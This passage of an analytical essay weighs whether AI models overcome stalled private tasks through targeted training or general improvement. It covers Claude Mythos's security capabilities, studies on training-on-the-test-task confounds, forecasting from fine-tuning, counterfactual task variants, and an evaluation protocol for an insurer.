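Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations because it considered the model's security skills dangerous. Valentine was talking about Codex, so Mythos can't be the model he praised. But the same question about training applies to Mythos, and Anthropic has answered it explicitly.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, reporting that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. Anthropic's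 statement is weaker than that, because a developer could truthfully make it after giving a model thousands of exercises in repairing insecure code, as long as the purpose was to make it a better programmer.

One AI researcher outside Anthropic, who stresses that he has no inside information, suspects that the company used targeted reinforcement learning. He considers security a nearly ideal subject for it, because developers can download a huge variety of software for models to practise on, and checking whether an attempt succeeded is far easier than succeeding. Anthropic already had simulated environments for training coding agents, and its safety staff had built others to measure security skills, which engineers could easily convert into training tasks.

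He also points out that Mythos improved enormously in security, substantially in programming and less in most other areas, whereas a larger model with more pretraining usually improves more evenly. He predicts that existing open models could reach similar skill within about a year if somebody trained them in the same way. If that happened with an old base model, it would show how much targeted training can do, but it wouldn't establish how Anthropic trained Mythos.

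Independent measurements confirm a jump, but it was clearest in exploiting security flaws, which ZeroPath's test doesn't centre on. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

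The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this kind of search, so part of the rise presumably came from more people looking. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos is better mainly at judging their severity and avoiding false alarms. Valentine had complained about false alarms in 2025, so even this modest improvement could make a large difference to a company like his.

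A sudden jump also doesn't have to come from targeted training. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated intrusion with 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never reached the end. Mythos completed an average of 22 and reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting only complete successes would make the ability look new, but the average number of steps rose by about a third. The institute also found that no model could complete any of its expert-level security challenges before April 2025, the month after Valentine's essay, and that Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts. The uneven pattern of Mythos's gains is therefore weaker evidence of targeted training than it first appears.

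OpenAI had begun training models directly to find security flaws by February, and presumably continued with GPT-5.5. If Anthropic did nothing comparable, its general improvements produced better results at exploitation than OpenAI's general improvements and direct training combined. That would be strong evidence that general improvements are powerful, but it is also a reason to wonder how much security practice Anthropic's programming exercises contained. Outsiders can't determine that without the training records.

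### How much a stall predicts

When Valentine wrote his essay, the stall had lasted about seven months. Models then became much more useful for ZeroPath's work, perhaps within a year of the essay. Someone who had forecast that models would keep failing, and that only training on ZeroPath's work would change this, would have been wrong about the first part. The lack of progress over several releases was a poor guide to the following releases, even though it was reported by a competent team with every reason to notice progress.

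The second forecast was that any improvement would have to come from training. Whether it was right depends on what the training covers. Nobody has reported that a developer trained a model on ZeroPath's private cases. Even if OpenAI's direct training or a similar effort at Anthropic explains the whole change, it was domain training, using security problems from elsewhere. So the case doesn't support the claim that a developer needed to train on the private test itself. It leaves open whether models needed dedicated security training or whether better general programming ability would have been enough.

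The answer might also differ for other private tasks, because security is an unusually favourable field. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, thinks security may suit language models better than any other problem in software engineering. Flaws follow patterns, the public record of past flaws is huge, and a model can test its ideas and learn from the results. The insurer's language and the slides of Patel's biologist have no such public record, so a stall on either task could well last longer than ZeroPath's did.

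## How to tell which explanation is right

A competent team drew the wrong conclusion from the stall at ZeroPath, so we need to know what evidence would have been better. The training view is that models will keep failing a task until somebody trains them on it, and the general view is that general improvement will be enough. Most of the evidence people cite fits both views.

### How far each observation moves the odds

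Suppose a manager at the insurer starts out thinking the two views equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the effect of any new observation:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the training view is right ÷ its probability if the general view is right)

Both explanations are consistent with today's models failing the task. If that failure has a probability of 0.9 under each, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Testing five more of today's models makes little difference, because both explanations predict that those will fail too.

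Now suppose the score stays flat over three model releases. The manager gives this a probability of 0.5 if the training view is right, because the score could still drift upwards for minor reasons, and 0.1 if the general view is right. Then an engineer fine-tunes a model on 200 of the 300 past cases, and its score rises a lot. The manager gives this result a probability of 0.7 if the training view is right and 0.4 if the general view is right. Supporters of the general view also expect training to help, and deny only that it is necessary.

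| Observation | Probability on the training view | Probability on the general view | Odds afterwards | Chance that the training view is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The model fails today | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The score stays flat over three releases | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 200 training examples produce a large gain | 0.7 | 0.4 | 8.75 to 1 | 90% |

All these probabilities are invented, and the 90% depends heavily on them. Somebody impressed by how ZeroPath's stall ended might set the probability of a flat score under the general view at 0.3 instead of 0.1, which would lower the final odds to about 2.9 to 1, or 74%. A manager who started at 9 to 1 against the training view would reach roughly even odds from the same evidence.

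The probabilities for the training experiment also have to reflect the flat score. The score may have been flat because the reviewers apply standards that nobody wrote down. Examples would teach a model those standards, so a large gain becomes more likely on the general view as well. Raising that probability from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the final figure to 85%.

A third explanation is that the test is broken. Suppose the manager initially gives this a 10% chance and each of the other two views 45%, and that a broken test makes failure certain and a flat score 90% likely. After the failure and three flat releases, the chance that the test is broken is 27%. The training view is still five times as likely as the general view, but its probability is only 61%. A long stall is therefore a good reason to recheck the test.

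A success can move the odds much further. Suppose the next general model passes 45 of the 50 requests with only the manual in its prompt. The manager might give that result a probability of 0.4 if the general view is right and 0.02 if the training view is right, to allow for a leak. This divides the odds on the training view by 20, taking them from 8.75 to 1 in favour to more than 2 to 1 against.

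### Giving every model the same training

A newer model may beat an older one at a task because it is a better model, or just because it had more training on that kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried to separate the two by giving every model the same task training before comparing them. They divided 56 open, pretrained-only models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to mention in technical reports practices such as mixing instructions and answers into pretraining data.

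The researchers tested older and newer models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems. For the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the newer models led by only half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The gap narrowed mostly because the older models improved, including some that had scored no better than guessing and gained more than ten points.

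They also created such a gap on purpose by fine-tuning some of the older models on the task. These models then scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without that training. Training both groups further removed the gap.

The newer models had apparently practised a format more than they had memorised particular questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no real lead when the researchers counted the continuation each model gave the highest probability as its answer. They led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions listed the options to choose from. Training on the MMLU practice questions removed this lead too. The practice material therefore only had to resemble the kind of task, which makes this a case of domain training.

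The insurer could take an older and a newer open model pretrained with similar amounts of computation, fine-tune both on the same 200 cases, and test them on the other 100 before and after fine-tuning. If the newer model scores higher only before fine-tuning, its lead probably came from extra training on similar work. If it still scores higher afterwards, something more general has improved.

Two hundred cases may be too few for the older model to catch up, so the newer model might keep its lead only because the older one had too little practice. The comparison also holds pretraining computation constant, although more computation is one of the main things the general view relies on. In the study, scores still rose steadily with computation after all the models had the same practice. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that newer models get more out of the same computation,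 but not against gains from scale.

A follow-up suggests that tests rank models more consistently once the models have had equal practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 tests and compared the rankings. Average agreement between tests, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two tests agreed about which of two models was better 76% of the time before the training and 88% after. After the training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

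These results partly support both explanations. Much of the disagreement between tests came from differences in preparation, which fits the training view, but the models' capacity to benefit from preparation largely reflected a single general factor. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, most of the tests were multiple-choice, and every test came with at least 1,000 training examples. Zhang and colleagues also left out six tests that gave odd results in fine-tuning, for instance because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve, and some private tasks might give similar results.

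### Forecasting from fine-tuned models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to forecast when later models would manage a task without it. They studied tasks on which models score no better than guessing up to some level of general ability and then start to improve. They measured general ability by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, which is lower for better models. Their formula for accuracy is

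accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement starts and A sets how steep the improvement is. Fine-tuning on the task moves E to a higher loss, so weaker models begin to succeed, and more examples move it further. With D training examples, they found that

E = k × (log D)^α + C

fitted well, where k, α and C come from the data. To forecast unaided success, they set D to the handful of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

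In an invented case with α = 1, models start to succeed at a loss of 2.0 after training on 200 examples and at 1.9 after training on 50. Each fourfold cut in the number of examples lowers this threshold by 0.1, so a model given three examples in the prompt should start to succeed at a loss of about 1.7.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, which scored about as well as guessing on four public tests. They then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and all four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the true threshold. On MMLU, they could make the forecast using models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to succeed. The figure was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA, a grammar test, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. If developers quadrupled computation every year, the MMLU forecast would come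 about a year before the first model succeeded.

They also tried APPS, a hard programming test on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They forecast that a model of the same type would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large.

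For the insurer, an engineer would fine-tune several sizes of one open model on 25, 50, 100 and 200 cases, then extrapolate to zero cases to estimate the threshold of ability at which a model would start to succeed without fine-tuning. A threshold close to the ability of existing models would favour the general view, while one far beyond any plausible model would favour the training view. However, the method has only been shown to work on tasks that larger models were already known to solve, so it hasn't been tested on a lasting failure. The smallest useful training sets often had a few hundred examples, which is about all the insurer has. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

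Fine-tuning may move the threshold by speeding up the learning of a new ability or by bringing out one that the model already has. Because it is unclear which, a large gain from 200 examples justifies only a modest ratio, such as 0.7 to 0.4. If the training brought out an existing ability, a better prompt or the next model might have done the same.

### Rerunning a secret test

A company can also keep a test secret and run it on each new model, as ZeroPath did. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes several people who do this informally. One had written ten logic puzzles about two years earlier. DeepSeek's model solved two and OpenAI's o3-mini-high solved three, a difference too small to be meaningful.

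The insurer would learn more by running every model in two harnesses. One keeps the same prompt and tools, so that only the model changes. An engineer adapts the other to each model, spending the same number of hours each time so that later models don't get more attention. The insurer then compares the trend in each harness with a general capability index, which combines many public tests into one score. The single factor that Zhang and colleagues found gives some reason to think such an index measures something real, although developers' preparation for public tests can inflate it.

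| Score in the frozen harness | Score in the adapted harness | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the index | Rises with the index | General improvement |
| Flat | Rises with the index | The old harness held newer models back |
| Flat while the index rises | Flat while the index rises | The training view, or a broken test |
| Jumps while the index barely moves | Jumps while the index barely moves | Training aimed at the field, or a leak |

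With only 50 requests, the insurer should keep each model's result for every request, not just the total. Say the old model passes 6 and the new one passes 12. If the new model passes the same 6 and gains 6 others, chance alone would produce such a one-sided change only about 3% of the time. If it gains 9 and loses 3, the totals are the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The insurer should also average over several attempts at each request.

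This is the most direct test of the general view, but it is slow because it can't be run until new models come out. The test also stops being secret if a developer trains on the insurer's prompts, so the contract has to forbid that.

### Changing the rules of the task

When a model succeeds at a task, changing the rules shows whether it has learned a general procedure or only the familiar version. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and music. In base 9, for example, a column carries over at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9.

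A model might fail the changed version only because it missed the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easy check, such as asking for the next whole number after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so it mostly understood the rule, but it still couldn't add reliably. They also invented a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. On programs where this mattered, GPT-4's success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

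These gaps are weaker evidence for the training view than they look, because solved examples closed much of the arithmetic gap. Accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% with 16 of them in the prompt. GPT-4 is also an old model. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) reports newer results from questions about databases and altered copies of them. GPT-5.4-Mini had no gap when the answer was in a single cell, a 10-point gap on questions that combined tables, and a 19-point gap on those with the longest reasoning, where accuracy fell from 77% to 58%. The gaps were smaller in stronger models but did not disappear.

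The changed version may also be harder regardless of the model's training data, just as people who grew up with base 10 are slower in base 9. Someone therefore needs to check that the two versions are about equally difficult. A gap under changed rules is also evidence only about one model in one harness. In *EsoLang-Bench*, the gap between Python and obscure languages nearly disappeared once the best agents could write code generators.

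The insurer would use this method once a model starts to pass. Its staff could rename every keyword in the language, then change a rule, such as making a 30-day limit include the thirtieth day when it previously didn't. They would update the manual to match and time a colleague on both versions to compare their difficulty. A model that passes 45 of the original requests and 43 of the altered ones has learned to work from a manual. One that drops from 45 to 12 has probably learned this particular language, perhaps from the insurer's own files.

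### Comparing the task with a model's abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for predicting how well a model should do on a task, given its general abilities. The system rates each task on 18 scales, with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the task is and how much work it contains. A language model assigns the levels by following written descriptions. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

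The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and ran 15 models on them, which gave each model a level of ability on every scale. In their simplest illustration, a model should fail a question that demands 4 on one scale because its ability on that scale is only 2, even though it meets the question's demands on the other three. In practice they got better forecasts by training a small program on the levels. It predicted success on individual questions better than programs that worked from the text of the question, especially for tasks and tests it hadn't seen.

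This lets us test the two views without waiting for new models. Suppose the scales predict that a model with the manual should pass 30 of the insurer's 50 requests, and it passes 6. Its general abilities seem sufficient, so something specific to the task is missing, perhaps training. If the scales instead predict 6 passes, ordinary difficulty explains the failure, and a model with better general abilities should pass more. The ability profile also shows which abilities to watch. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length improved logical and quantitative reasoning.

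The scale for unusual tasks is meant to account for the possibility that a model has seen similar material before, so a forecast that includes it already contains part of the training view's explanation. The insurer should compare forecasts with and without the scale, and have a person check the levels, since a language model might misjudge the difficulty of a language it has never seen. The system has mostly dealt with questions from existing tests, so its forecasts for long tasks that involve tools would be less reliable.

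### Failures that developers may have fixed

The LessWrong post on surprising failures collects simple tasks that leading models of early 2025 failed. Its writer thought that developers might fix those failures after reading about them, in which case later success on the same tasks would give "zero evidence" that a model can handle new ones. The writer argues that the tasks need no special skill, so having to train models on them would show that other training generalises badly. The post doesn't claim that the tasks are beyond such models.

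One of the examples was a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares. Claude 3.7 made impossible moves, and GPT-4.5 claimed that 30 moves was the minimum, although a solver found a solution in 15. But when the writer first asked Claude how to approach such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. Then, given the actual puzzle, it wrote and ran code that found the 15-move solution. Claude therefore already had the ability and needed only a better prompt to use it. The writer reasonably regards that need as a real weakness, but fixing it doesn't require training on sliding puzzles.

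A later model's success on the task is "zero evidence" of good generalisation only if the developer almost certainly fixed the failure. Suppose a fix guarantees success, and that without one, a model that generalises well succeeds 80% of the time and a model that generalises badly succeeds 10% of the time. If the chance of a fix is 90%, the good generaliser succeeds 98% of the time and the bad one 91%, so success is almost no evidence of good generalisation. If the chance of a fix is 20%, the figures are 84% and 28%, so success is three times as likely for the good generaliser. If the task is private and no developer has seen it, there is no fix, and success is eight times as likely for the good generaliser.

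Success on the insurer's test is therefore much better evidence than success on a puzzle from a popular post. The same reasoning applies to well-known tests. In an online discussion of Claude's progress at Pokémon, one participant assumed that developers optimise for anything people talk about a lot, but was satisfied when another pointed to a statement on the game broadcast that Claude had never been trained on any Pokémon game. Like Anthropic's statement about Mythos, though, this denial does not rule out training on similar material, such as other video games.

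The post's position also risks being untestable, because no result can change anyone's mind if failures count against general ability but successes never count for it. The remedy is to write a second set of tasks of the same kind and keep it private. If the post's writer had done that, a later model's success on the private set would have been hard to dismiss.

### A protocol for the insurer

A company with a few hundred cases could combine these tests as follows.

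1. **Write down predictions.** Before running anything, somebody who holds each view gives a probability for every result that would matter, such as a flat score over three releases. Disagreements are easier to settle in this form. In the Pokémon discussion, the sceptic guessed that less than 10% of the gain from training on automatically graded tasks would carry over to other tasks, which at least gives an experiment something to refute.
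2. **Repair the test.** Two specialists check the 50 requests and the marking, and the prompt includes the manual and any unwritten conventions.
3. **Divide the past cases.** An engineer sets aside 200 of the 300 for training and locks away the other 100.
4. **Record a baseline.** The engineer runs two or three leading models five times on each request, in a frozen harness and an adapted one, under a contract that forbids training on the prompts.
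5. **Fine-tune open models.** The engineer trains an older and a newer model on 25, 50, 100 and 200 cases and scores them on the locked cases. The gain also supplies the denominator for a transfer ratio.
6. **Repeat the baseline at each major release.** The insurer compares results request by request and plots them against a general index.
7. **Alter the task when a model passes.** Staff rename the keywords, change some rules and run the test again.

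The insurer should also decide in advance how it will act on the results. It might train its own copy if, after three releases, the general models have gained fewer than 5 requests in either harness while a fine-tuned model passes at least 80 of the 100 locked cases. Waiting looks better if a general model has gained 10 or more requests and keeps those gains when the keywords change. If the results fall in between, the specialist keeps checking the code by hand until the next release.
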